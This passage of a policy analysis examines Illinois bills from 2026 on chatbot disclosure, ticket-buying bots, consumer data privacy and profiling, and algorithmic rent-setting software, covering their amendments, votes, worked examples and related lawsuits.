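Ventura filed two versions of SB 317, the second replacing the first. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 317* (2026) of 11 May covered only conversations "in the course of trade or commerce", which it defined as those in which someone sells or offers to sell goods or services. A bot that handled complaints or returns might not have been covered, because it was not selling anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 317* (2026) of 19 May dropped that limit and so covered the help conversations that Ventura had complained about. The Senate Democrats' statement on the day the bill passed still described the old version, with its reference to trade or commerce.

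The new text also added the seven-day notice period, the rules on language and spoken disclosures, and a statement that product liability suits remained possible. It replaced "software" with "product", using the same definition that causes doubt in SB 316. Of these changes, only the notice period clearly favored business.

The Executive Committee had backed the first version 13–0 but endorsed the second 11–2 on 20 May. The roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 317* (2026) shows that Neil Anderson and John Curran, both Republicans, voted no. Their reasons are not on record. The obvious possible reasons are the bill's wider reach and its product liability wording, but the wording is the less likely one because both men voted that same afternoon for the amendment to SB 316, which had similar wording. The other two Republicans on the committee, Rezin and Jil Tracy, voted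 yes. Rezin's own bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), would also have required chatbots to identify themselves, and would have gone further by making companies liable for harmful or incorrect information.

The objection, whatever it was, did not last. The Senate adopted the second amendment and passed SB 317 by 56–1 on 21 May. FastDemocracy's *Business-Tech* lists both Anderson and Curran among the 56 who voted for the bill.

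### A shop's support bot and a role-play app

Suppose both bills had become law. A furniture shop in Peoria has a bot on its website that tracks deliveries and arranges returns. Another company runs an app in which users talk to invented characters that remember them and send messages such as "You seemed sad last night. Did you sleep?"

| | Shop's support bot | Role-play companion app |
|---|---|---|
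| Covered by SB 316 | No | Yes |
| Covered by SB 317 | Yes | Unclear |
| Notice at the start | Yes | Yes |
| Reminder every three hours | No | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol | No | Yes |
| Limits on sexual material for minors | No | Yes |
| Seven days' notice before the state sues | Yes | Not under SB 316 |

SB 316 does not cover the shop's bot, which does not simulate a relationship and would be exempt anyway as a customer service tool. If a customer complaining about a late sofa typed that they wanted to die, neither bill would require the bot to mention a crisis line. The shop would only have to show its notice at the start of the chat.

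The app has all three features of a companion. If a user opens it at 8 p.m. and is still talking to the same character at 11, the app must give its notice at the start and again by 11. If the user mentions being 15 and the operator has a right to read the chat, the operator then knows that the user is a minor and must take reasonable measures to keep the character from producing sexual material. The app must also refer the user to a crisis service if they talk about suicide, and it must not claim to be human if they ask whether the character is real.

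SB 317 may also cover the app. It defines a "conversational customer service artificial intelligence system" as any product that uses AI to converse with a consumer in real time, whether or not it provides customer service. When Ventura removed the limit to trade and commerce, she extended the bill to chatbots that handle returns, but she also removed the clearest reason to exclude companion chatbots. A court might rely on the words "customer service" to exclude the app. Otherwise, the operator could satisfy both bills with one well-placed notice at the start, provided the notice also met SB 317's rules on font size and color.

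## SB 318: a ban on bots that buy event tickets

SB 318 became law, unlike the two chatbot bills. From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal in Illinois to use a bot to buy more tickets than a sale allows or to get past an online queue. The version that its sponsor, Steve Stadelman of Rockford, announced in May would also have stopped resellers from posing as official sellers and made venues disclose how many tickets they were holding back. Legislators removed both rules before the final vote.

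### How brokers get round ticket limits

If a venue limits each buyer to four tickets, the ticket site has to work out whether two orders come from the same person. It compares details such as accounts, email addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses, which identify an internet connection. A bot can order through hundreds of accounts at once, each with its own email and IP address, so one broker looks like hundreds of fans. It can also fill in forms much faster than a person.

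Brokers can do much the same without bots. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued the broker Key Investment Group. The FTC accuses it of evading purchase limits and reselling hundreds of thousands of tickets, including some for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, at inflated prices, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* (2026). The company says it used no bots. The Daily Record (2026) reports that the alleged methods were sham identities, external hardware and crowdsourcing.

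### The federal law and the enforcement gap

The FTC sued under the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, which Congress passed in 2016. According to the FTC's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*, the law bars people from circumventing a ticket seller's online controls. It also bars them from selling a ticket obtained that way if they took part in the violation, could have controlled it or should have known about it. The law covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues with more than 200 seats. Fines run up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review.

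The BOTS Act applies to more than bots. The text in Justia's *15 U.S.C. § 45c* (2019) covers "any person" who circumvents the controls. In *FTC v KIG April 2026* (2026), Judge George Levi Russell III refused to dismiss the case against Key Investment Group. He also let the company's constitutional challenge continue, and the FTC asked him in May to reconsider that decision, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

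When the Senate committee backed SB 318 on 13 May, Senator Steve Stadelman said federal law addressed some of the problems but left "gaps in enforcement and transparency". He was right about enforcement. The National Consumers League, a consumer group, noted the Key Investment Group suit was only the second time in nearly a decade that the FTC had enforced the BOTS Act.

But Illinois could already sue without a new law, because the BOTS Act lets state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers bring cases, as FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 45c* shows. Illinois used that power in September 2025, when it joined the FTC and six other states in suing Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics* lists claims under both the BOTS Act and Illinois consumer law.

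SB 318 does more for small venues, because it has no minimum number of seats. It also requires many venues to report the bots they discover, which gives the attorney general a new source of information.

### What the legislature removed

Stadelman's original bill, SB 3602, banned using a bot "or any other method" to get around ticket limits, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. He left out "or any other method" in the version he filed on 11 May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026), and the phrase was never restored.

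| | Announced, 11 May | Passed by the Senate, 21 May | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using bots to evade limits or queues | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Resellers falsely claiming an affiliation | Banned | Banned | No rule |
| Disclosing withheld tickets | Required | No rule | No rule |
| Who must report bots | Any place of entertainment that sells tickets, and its agents | Same | Permanent venues and their agents, with exemptions |
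| Penalty for using bots | Up to $2,000 per knowing violation | Up to $2,000 per violation | Consumer Fraud Act penalties |
| Who can enforce the bot ban | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, state's attorneys and people who suffer damage |

Stadelman cut the disclosure rule in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026), which he filed on 20 May. Promoters often hold back seats for sponsors, fan clubs or the artist's guests, and under the rule, fans would have learned how many tickets were being withheld. A week earlier, he had listed hidden ticket inventory among the problems the bill would address. He did not mention it in his statement when the Senate passed the bill.

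The ban on false affiliation lasted longer. SB 3602 would have required a reseller to get written consent before using an artist's or venue's name or logo in a misleading way, or calling itself "official". The May version banned only false statements likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Stadelman's second amendment deleted prosecutors' power to enforce this ban through the Consumer Fraud Act, so the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0318 Engrossed* contained the ban but no means of enforcing it. A House *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* removed the ban on 28 May.

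Neither the amendments nor the sponsors' public statements explain these cuts. The disclosure rule would have burdened venues, promoters and ticket companies, and the affiliation ban would have burdened resellers. Dropping both may have helped the bill pass without opposition, but that is a guess.

Neither SB 318 nor HB 4984, the other ticket bill that Pritzker signed that day, bans "deceptive websites", although Live Nation Entertainment welcomed such a ban after the signing in *Illinois' Ban on Speculative Ticketing and Deceptive URLs Protects Fans and Artists*. Miller (2026) recounts in *It's just a bill* that Chicago arts groups had complained in April about look-alike sites with convincing names and real company logos. Illinois's general law on deceptive trade practices already forbids businesses to confuse customers about their affiliations, so the state can still act against such sites,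 though a specific rule would have made those cases simpler.

### What the Act bans

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0474* defines a bot as automated software that carries out repetitive tasks and is meant to pass for a person online or copy what a person does there. Browser features that fill in forms, and password managers, do not count. Nobody may use or create one or more bots to:

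- buy more tickets than the posted limit for an online sale;
- use multiple IP addresses, accounts or email addresses to exceed that limit;
- circumvent or disable an online queue, waiting period, presale code or similar control.

The ban on multiple accounts applies only when someone uses a bot, although Shaw Local's *Ticket bot bill, Glock ban, e-bikes still up in the air* (2026) described the bill as prohibiting "bots or multiple accounts", and Stadelman's statements used similar wording. A broker who opened twenty accounts and bought the tickets by hand would not violate the Act, nor would one who paid twenty people to buy them. The words "or any other method" in SB 3602 would have covered both cases.

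This is a serious gap, because Key Investment Group's defense is that it used no bots. The federal law is broader on this point and, unlike SB 318, also bans the sale of improperly obtained tickets.

### The duty to report

A venue that sells tickets, or an agent that handles the sales, such as Ticketmaster, must report any known violation to the attorney general within a reasonable time after discovering it. The report must describe the violation, give any available information about who was involved, and list the steps the venue or agent has taken or plans to take to prevent more violations.

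Representative Nabeela Syed of Palatine, the bill's House sponsor, narrowed this duty two days before the final vote. Her successful *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026) limits it to permanent structures and exempts school stadiums, county fairs, hotels and facilities "primarily owned or operated by a professional sports team or franchise". The House set aside another *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026) that she filed the same day, which expressly included baseball, football and hockey games and had no exemption for teams.

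The exemption depends on who owns or runs the building, not on the event. A concert at a baseball team's own ballpark is exempt, but a football game at a city-owned stadium could be covered. The duty probably doesn't apply to a festival in a park, because there is no permanent structure. Using a bot to buy tickets for any of these events is still illegal.

Syed filed a one-line *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026) to delete the word "known." The House committee never adopted the amendment, but LegiScan's summary wrongly describes the change as part of the bill. The deletion would have made little difference, because the duty begins only when a venue discovers a violation.

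The bigger weakness is that a company can avoid having to report bots by not looking for them. Ticket companies may also profit from resale, and according to the National Consumers League, some of Key Investment Group's tickets were listed again on Ticketmaster's own resale platform. But a venue that finds a bot and does not report it violates the Act and can face the same penalties as the broker.

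### Penalties and private lawsuits

The House replaced the Senate's $2,000 penalty with the remedies in the Consumer Fraud Act. News reports kept quoting the old figure. *Pritzker to sign junk fee, 'ghost ticketing' bans* (Moore, 2026) still quoted it on the day of the signing.

Suppose a broker's bot makes 250 purchases of four tickets each, all for resale. The Senate version counted each purchase as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty would have been $500,000. The new penalty comes from the Consumer Fraud Act, which SB 316 would also have relied on. The maximum under that act is $50,000, or $12.5 million if a court finds intent to defraud and counts each purchase separately. Prosecutors would have good reason to argue that creating hundreds of false accounts shows intent to defraud.

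The change also made private lawsuits possible. *Illinois to ban automated ticket scalping, reselling 'ghost tickets'* (Reed, 2026) quotes Syed as saying, "An individual can sue someone for this." To sue, a consumer must still have suffered actual damage. Someone who paid $400 for a $100 ticket has a better claim than someone who missed the concert and kept their money. Even the buyer would have to find out who ran the bot and prove that it caused the higher price, so the attorney general will probably bring most cases.

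### The votes and Syed's role

Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill itself. The only divided vote was on suspending the House rule about advance notice.

| Date | Vote on SB 318 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Senate Executive Committee, on the empty shell bill | 11–0 |
| 13 May 2026 | Senate Executive Committee, on the first amendment | 13–0 |
| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, on the second amendment | 11–0 |
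| 21 May | Full Senate, passage | 57–0 |
| 25 May | Full House, on suspending the notice rule | 66–29 |
| 28 May | House Executive Committee, on the amended bill | 12–0 |
| 30 May | House Executive Committee, on the last amendment | 12–0 |
| 31 May | Full House, passage | 117–0 |
| 31 May | Senate Executive Committee, on each of the two House amendments | 12–0 |
| 31 May | Full Senate, agreeing to the House amendments | 56–0 |

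Representative Bob Morgan sponsored the bill for six days, after Welch and before Syed. Syed filed all four House amendments, two of which became part of the law.

She told Reed that the 2022 ticket sale for the Eras Tour first drew her attention to the problem. She said some independent venues are so small that a bot can buy every ticket, and the room then stays empty because nobody will pay the higher price. When that happens, the venue also sells no food, drinks or merchandise.

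Venue owner Chris Bauman told a House committee about taking his son to a sold-out state high school basketball championship and finding the arena empty. He blamed scalpers who had bought all the tickets and refused to lower their prices. Reed does not say whether the scalpers used bots. SB 318 would not have stopped them if they bought the tickets by hand, and it does not limit resale prices.

### The June consumer laws

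Pritzker signed SB 318 and three other consumer bills on 25 June at Concord Music Hall in Chicago. HB 4984, which Syed filed in February and Stadelman sponsored in the Senate, bans "ghost" or speculative tickets. Resellers advertise these tickets before they have them, hoping to get them later. Miller reports that resellers were offering front-row seats for a Snoop Dogg concert at Ravinia, an outdoor music venue north of Chicago, before the venue had announced the show.

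The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0473* (2026) requires a reseller to own a ticket or have "actual or constructive possession" of it before listing it. Constructive possession means legal control of something without physically holding it. Resale marketplaces must ensure that their sellers comply. Three members of a House committee voted against the bill in March, but after an amendment it passed the House 112–0 and the Senate 58–0, according to LegiScan's *IL HB4984* (2026).

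HB 4984 complements the bot ban. Brokers who have sold tickets they do not have are under pressure to get them by any available means, including bots, and removing the early listings reduces that pressure.

HB 228 requires businesses to include all mandatory fees in the prices they advertise, before taxes. It covers ticket processing fees and hotel "resort fees". Economic Security Illinois Action (2026), an advocacy group, had campaigned for the bill for several years. HB 3561 requires "buy now, pay later" lenders to register with the state.

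SB 318 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its official copy and WGLT's *Illinois lawmakers crack down on junk fees, bots in online ticket sales* (2026). Reed reported that both ticket laws would take effect immediately, but only HB 4984, which became law on 25 June, has a clause providing for that.

### Is it an AI law?

The Act does not mention AI, and its text would have made sense as an ordinary consumer bill. Its definition of a bot covers a simple script that refreshes a page and fills in a form, and Congress was already legislating against ticket bots in 2016.

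The Senate Democrats treated the ticket-bot ban as an AI bill from the start. SB 3602 went to Cunningham's subcommittee on AI and social media in February, and the caucus lists Stadelman's ticket announcements on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence*. In his May statements, Stadelman said that AI "proliferates in the ticket sales marketplace". At the signing, he referred more broadly to "artificial intelligence and automated purchasing tools". In these statements he gave no example of a ticket bot that uses AI and no figures on how common such bots are.

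Pritzker instead presented SB 318 as part of a campaign against hidden fees, artificial scarcity and predatory lending. Moore linked that campaign to the cost of living and the governor's November election. Senator Sue Rezin's *Lawmakers Pass Ticket Sale Consumer Protection Bills* (2026) explains the bill to Republican constituents without mentioning AI.

The broad definition helps prosecutors, who will not have to prove that a program uses AI. It also leaves room for AI shopping assistants, because the Act bans only exceeding the ticket limit or getting around the seller's controls. A fan can ask an assistant to wait in the queue and buy two tickets when the limit is four. If the assistant opens five accounts and buys twenty tickets, it is almost certainly a bot under the Act, and the fan who used it is liable.

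## SB 340: consumer control over personal data and profiling

SB 340, sponsored by Senator Laura Murphy of Des Plaines, would give Illinois its first general privacy law, but it stalled in the House. The bill would let people tell companies to stop selling their personal data or using it to target advertisements. It would also ban companies from selling the most sensitive kinds of data. Murphy had filed a bill with the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2875* (2026), in January 2026.

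### Which companies it covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0340 Engrossed* covers companies that do business in Illinois or aim products at its residents, if they meet either of two tests:

- they collect or process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers in a calendar year, not counting data they use only to complete a payment;
- they get more than 25% of their gross revenue from selling personal data, and handle the data of at least 25,000 consumers.

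The bill would cover a data broker with files on 30,000 Illinois residents if most of its revenue came from selling those files. An online shop that sells no data would not be covered, even with 90,000 Illinois customers.

Most of the duties fall on "controllers", the companies that decide why and how to use the data. "Processors", such as cloud storage firms, handle data on a controller's behalf and mainly have to follow its instructions and keep the data secure.

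The bill's long list of exemptions includes state and local government, as well as banks, credit unions, insurers and other financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. The bill also exempts patient records, credit reporting that follows the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, and data about employees and job applicants that a business uses only in that context. Small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, would have to obey only the ban on selling sensitive data.

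### Opting out

Consumers could ask a company for the data it holds about them, correct or delete it, and get a copy of what they had provided so they could take it to another company. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data to third parties, and profiling that leads to automated decisions with major effects on their lives.

To opt out, a consumer could write to each company or turn on a browser setting that sends an opt-out signal to every website. The setting could not be on by default. A company would have 45 days to respond to a request, could take another 45 if needed, and would have to offer an appeal if it refused. For teenagers between 13 and 16, a company that knows the user's age would instead need consent before selling their data or using it for targeted advertising.

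Targeted advertising means choosing advertisements based on a person's activity over time on unaffiliated websites or apps. A shoe shop could therefore still advertise boots to someone who had looked at boots on its own site.

The bill's definition of personal data excludes "pseudonymous data", which could weaken the opt-out. A company files pseudonymous data under a code instead of a name and keeps the key to the code separately. Advertising companies often track people this way, and they could argue that their profiles are not personal data. A court might reject that argument because other sections assume that the bill covers pseudonymous data, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by not excluding it from the definition.

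### The ban on selling sensitive data

The second mechanism needs no action by the consumer. A company could not sell sensitive data even with the person's consent. The bill counts the following as sensitive:

- data revealing race or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a health condition, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status;
- biometric or genetic data used to identify someone;
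- the data of a child the company knows to be under 13;
- a location accurate to within 1,750 feet;
- data revealing that someone was the victim of a crime;
- government identification numbers, such as Social Security numbers.

A navigation app could use a driver's location to give directions but could not sell it to a data broker. It is less clear whether a list of people who buy glucose monitors "reveals" a health condition, since whoever bought the list would have to infer that those people have diabetes.

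A company could collect or use sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer had requested, and would generally also need consent. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Murphy measure to protect consumers sensitive data advances in Senate* overstates this rule by calling it a ban on collecting sensitive data.

The advocacy group Consumer Reports supported the bill largely because of these provisions. Its senior policy analyst, Matt Schwartz, said that sensitive information was "routinely sold to dozens of third-party businesses that have no right to it". An opt-out is a poor remedy because most people have never heard of the businesses they would have to contact.

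### Profiling and the AI package

SB 340 defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict such things as a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behavior. This is one of the main things companies use AI for, though the bill does not mention AI. Senator Michael Hastings, a Democrat, said the bill offered safeguards against "an opaque AI-driven decision-making model", according to WAND's *Bipartisan AI safety, privacy bills await action in Illinois House*.

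When the package passed, the Illinois Senate Democrats said the bill would protect people from algorithmic profiling in loan approvals, job screenings and insurance rates. But the bill exempts insurers, banks and most other lenders, and data that employers use only to consider job applicants, which weakens all three examples. The opt-out would matter more for housing, education and "essential goods or services", which are also on the bill's list of major decisions.

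The bill would do little to stop companies from training AI models on their customers' data. Section 19 lets a company use data for internal research to develop or improve its products, as long as the use is necessary and proportionate.

### A loan application scored from bought data

Suppose Nadia applies to an online lender for a $4,000 loan. The lender buys a file on her from a data broker that compiled it for advertisers, so assume that federal credit-reporting rules do not apply. The file shows where she shops, that she has moved three times in two years, and that her phone is regularly at a dialysis clinic. The lender's software scores her at 43 and automatically rejects anyone below 50.

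This fits the definition of profiling, and she is denied a loan as a result. But the lender is almost certainly a financial institution under federal law, so SB 340 would not let her demand anything from it. She could still use the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal.

She could demand more from the broker if it met one of the size tests and was not a small business. She could then see her file, correct the number of moves in it, delete the file or opt out of future sales. The broker could not lawfully have sold the clinic visits to anyone.

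If the lender is instead a large appliance chain that occasionally lets customers pay later, it is probably not a financial institution.

| What Nadia could demand under SB 340 | From the online lender | From the appliance chain |
|---|---|---|
| See, correct or delete the bought data | No | Yes |
| Opt out of automated scoring | No | Probably |
| Reasons for the refusal | No | No |
| A new decision after correcting an error | No | No |

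The chain could not turn Nadia away just for opting out. But it could keep scoring everyone who had not opted out, and keep its formula secret if it was a trade secret. It could also leave the final decision to an employee who could see the score. The opt-out covers "automated decisions", a term the bill does not define, and the chain could argue that an employee's decision is not automated. It might also argue that the opt-out did not apply at all, because Section 19 allows steps that a consumer requests before entering into a contract.

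If the scoring posed a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or financial injury, the chain would have to write an assessment weighing the benefits against the risks. State prosecutors could demand to see the assessment, but the public could not.

### What Illinois left out of the Minnesota model

Murphy modeled SB 340 on Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2025. The Minnesota act's best-known provision is the right to question the result of profiling. In Minnesota, Nadia could ask the appliance chain why it had refused her and, where feasible, what she could have done to get a different result. She could also review the data behind the decision. If the data was wrong, the chain would have to correct it and decide again.

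| | Minnesota | SB 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 and over 25% of revenue | Same |
| Right to question a profiling decision | Yes | No |
| Who received a consumer's data | A list of specific third parties | General categories, unless a specific list is readily available |
| Collecting sensitive data | With consent | Only if strictly necessary, and generally with consent |
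| Selling sensitive data | With consent | Banned |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and county state's attorneys |
| Chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit | Ended in January 2026 | 30 days, until 2029 |

SB 340 is stricter on sensitive data than Minnesota's law but weaker on profiling. An opt-out is useful only before a decision, but few applicants know that software is about to score them. Minnesota's right to question a decision helps after a refusal, when people have a reason to look into what happened.

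Murphy's bill seems to have included this right at first. LegiScan's summary still lists it, and the engrossed text twice refers to a paragraph (8) in a list of rights that now ends at (7). The two later amendments did not change that list, so Murphy probably cut the right in her second amendment, filed on 19 May. The official record contains no explanation for the cut. Removing the right does not seem to have been a priority for the software industry, whose trade group did not object to it in a letter to Murphy on 14 May.

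### Biometric data

Illinois already has one of the country's strictest privacy laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Before a company collects people's fingerprints or face scans, it must tell them in writing and get their written permission. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, without showing any other harm.

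Potential damages grew very large after the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan counted as a separate violation, so a worker who clocked in by fingerprint could have thousands of claims. The court suggested that legislators clarify their intent. In 2024 they passed SB 2979, which treats the initial collection as one violation, however many scans follow. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Senate approved the bill 46–13, with Cunningham speaking for it. *BIPA Reform on the Horizon*, by the law firm Amundsen Davis, called SB 2979 the first amendment to BIPA.

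SB 340 would keep the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and people's right to sue under it, and companies covered by both laws would have to follow both. A shopper could sue a store that scanned her face without permission, but only the state could sue if the store sold her location data. School districts would be exempt from SB 340, and SB 415 covers biometric data in schools.

CCIA (2026) argued that SB 340 conflicts with BIPA. SB 340's definition of a sale excludes several kinds of transfer, such as sending data to a processor, and BIPA has no matching exceptions. CCIA was right that SB 340's exceptions would not protect a company in a BIPA lawsuit. But a company could comply with both laws by following the stricter rule, as SB 340 expressly requires for biometric data.

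CCIA also wanted to exclude mathematical representations of a face or fingerprint that nobody could turn back into the original. That would leave a large gap, because facial recognition works by comparing such representations and can identify a person in a crowd even if nobody can reconstruct the face from them.

### The business case against the bill

The first version of SB 340 would have let consumers sue companies. BSA's *Concerns with SB 340, the Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026) praised the bill's structure but urged Murphy to remove this right. It argued that private lawsuits often focus on technical violations, citing litigation under BIPA. BSA added that no other state's comprehensive privacy law allows private suits over privacy violations.

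The senators' usual reply to the patchwork objection, that Illinois was matching other states, would not have worked here. Murphy dropped private lawsuits in her second amendment. Her fourth, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 340* (2026) of 21 May, also ruled out private suits under the Consumer Fraud Act, which had still been possible. These concessions would leave consumers entirely dependent on prosecutors having the time and money to act.

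CCIA welcomed the change but still opposed the bill in a letter to the House Executive Committee on 22 May. Its main complaint was that the "strictly necessary" test was novel and would put Illinois businesses at a disadvantage, although Maryland already uses the test. CCIA also described it as a limit on personal data in general, but it applies only to sensitive data. For other personal data, SB 340 uses the "reasonably necessary" standard that CCIA recommended.

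CCIA's concern for small start-ups seems inconsistent with the exemption for small businesses. Its point about "essential goods or services", which the bill does not define, is stronger. CCIA proposed replacing the phrase with "access to food and water", as in Texas and Virginia. That would be clearer but could leave out electricity and telephone service, so a longer list would be better.

CCIA also asked that only the attorney general enforce the bill, so that county prosecutors could not make inconsistent demands. Murphy kept the county prosecutors as enforcers, but they and the attorney general would have to send a warning letter and allow 30 days for a fix before suing. Another of her amendments, *Amendment to Senate Bill 340* (Illinois General Assembly, 20 May 2026), protects a processor from liability for a controller's violations if a binding contract limits what the processor may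 do with the data.

### How Republicans came round

Opposition to the bill in the Executive Committee was probably weaker than the 9–4 party-line vote on 13 May suggests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Executive Hearing Details* (2026) shows the same result for more than 20 other measures that day. A week later the committee backed Murphy's second amendment 12–1, and the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 340* (2026) lists only John Curran, the Republican leader, against it.

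The Senate passed the bill 54–3 the next day, so at least 14 of its 19 Republicans must have voted yes. FastDemocracy's *CIVIL LAW-TECH* lists Curran among them. The record includes no explanation of why he or the others changed their votes. The most likely reason is the end of private lawsuits, because it was the largest concession between the two committee votes.

Republicans had little reason to oppose the basic idea. Senator Sue Rezin had proposed her own Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act in *Amendment to Senate Bill 52* (2025). Her 2026 bill, *SB3548*, also included the right to opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and profiling. She voted against Murphy's first version in committee but became a chief co-sponsor of SB 340 a week later.

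## SB 343: software that sets rents for competing landlords

SB 343, from Senator Graciela Guzmán of Chicago, would ban landlords from using software that recommends rents based on their competitors' private data. It passed the Senate with no Republican votes, then stalled in the House. Guzmán's statements name one company, RealPage of Texas. The Illinois Senate Democrats say RealPage's software influences the rents of about 100,000 apartments in Chicago, roughly a third of the city's multifamily rentals.

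### How shared software can raise rents

A landlord with empty apartments normally doesn't know how many vacancies the building across the street has or what discounts it offers, so cutting the rent is the safest way to avoid losing tenants to it.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in its case against RealPage and several large landlords, explains how shared software removes that uncertainty. Landlords' systems send RealPage private data every day, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage's program uses the data from competing landlords to recommend rents to each of them, so they can draw on each other's figures without ever speaking to each other.

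Suppose two buildings, Elm and Oak, each have 100 similar apartments, 10 of them empty. Both charge $2,000 a month per apartment. To keep the arithmetic simple, every tenant in a building pays the same rent.

| | Elm: apartments rented | Elm: monthly income | Oak: apartments rented | Oak: monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 90 | $180,000 | 90 | $180,000 |
| Elm cuts to $1,900 | 100 | $190,000 | 80 | $160,000 |
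| Both charge $1,900 | 90 | $171,000 | 90 | $171,000 |
| Both charge $2,100 | 88 | $184,800 | 88 | $184,800 |

Elm gains $10,000 a month by cutting its rent and taking 10 of Oak's tenants. Oak then does better by matching the cut, so competition brings the rent down to $1,900. A program with both buildings' data can recommend $2,100 to each. A few tenants leave the area, but both landlords earn more than they would by competing, and the remaining tenants pay $200 more a month.

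Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). But if Elm and Oak each took $50 off the recommended rent, their tenants would still pay $150 more than under competition. The state also alleges that RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommendations automatically (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026).

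The Real Deal (2025) reported that RealPage insists its data has historically pushed rents lower. That could be true of some buildings, since a program may detect weak demand sooner than a manager would. But the claim is harder to reconcile with RealPage's own statement, quoted by Senator Wyden's office (2025), that landlords who use its product can "move in unison versus against each other".

### How much more renters paid

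The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordinated pricing had cost renters at least $3.8 billion and had added more than $100 to the monthly rent in Atlanta, Tampa and Dallas, PYMNTS reported. Such figures depend on an estimate of what landlords would have charged if they had competed, which nobody can observe directly.

For Chicago, Guzmán's press release cites the *Sanford Journal of Public Policy*, a student-run journal at Duke University, as saying that RealPage's recommendations can lead to rents 5 to 10% above market value. On a $2,000 apartment, that would be an extra $100 to $200 a month, in line with the federal estimate for the worst-affected cities.

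The same release blames the software for "artificial, double-digit rent increases", but these figures don't establish that. Rents across Chicago's neighborhoods rose 10% in a year, but that figure includes buildings that don't use RealPage, and some of the increase would have happened anyway.

### Where the RealPage cases stand

In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. Illinois is one of the states.

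| Case | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Renters' class action | Court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 |
| Justice Department against RealPage | Judge approved a settlement in May 2026 |
| Illinois and other states against RealPage | Continuing, after a court refused to dismiss it around the end of September 2026 |
| States against the landlords Greystar and LivCor | Settlements of $7 million each with nine states, including Illinois |
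| District of Columbia against RealPage and landlords | Judge canceled the trial date of 29 March 2027 |

The class action covers people who rented directly from landlords at properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. In *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, Strupp (2026) quotes a legal expert who said the settlement was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The settlement fund is less than a tenth of what the White House estimated renters lost.

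RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its federal settlement, but it agreed to change its software. It can no longer use landlords' confidential data to help set rents, WSOC-TV reported. The company may still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

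*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval of the deal on 19 May, two days before the Illinois Senate voted on SB 343. RealPage later argued that the deal left the states with nothing to sue over. The states disagreed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, and their case is going ahead.

The federal settlement makes SB 343 less urgent but not redundant. The settlement binds RealPage but no other software company, and Illinois officials and renters cannot enforce it as they could a state law.

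### What SB 343 would ban

The bill would amend the Illinois Antitrust Act, which already forbids competitors to agree on prices. Such an agreement is hard to prove with rent software because each landlord signs a separate contract with the software company. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0343 Engrossed* would add subsection (6), which bans "price coordination" whether or not anyone agreed to fix rents, and the state would not have to prove that rents rose.

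Price coordination has two parts, and the ban applies only if both are present:

- collecting competitors' nonpublic information, such as rents, occupancy rates or lease renewal dates, from two or more landlords;
- using it to recommend rents, fees, rental terms or occupancy levels to a landlord.

Information is nonpublic if it is less than 90 days old and unavailable to the general public, even if names have been removed from the data. The bill also covers recommendations made without software, so a human consultant could break the law.

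| Practice | Under SB 343 |
|---|---|
| A landlord's own software uses only its own leases and vacancies | Allowed |
| Software compares rents advertised on public websites | Allowed |
| A report gives average local rents but recommends none | Allowed |
| Software recommends rents using several rivals' leases from last month | Banned |
| A consultant phones five rivals for their latest signed rents, then recommends one | Banned |
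| Software recommends rents using rivals' leases from four months ago | Allowed |
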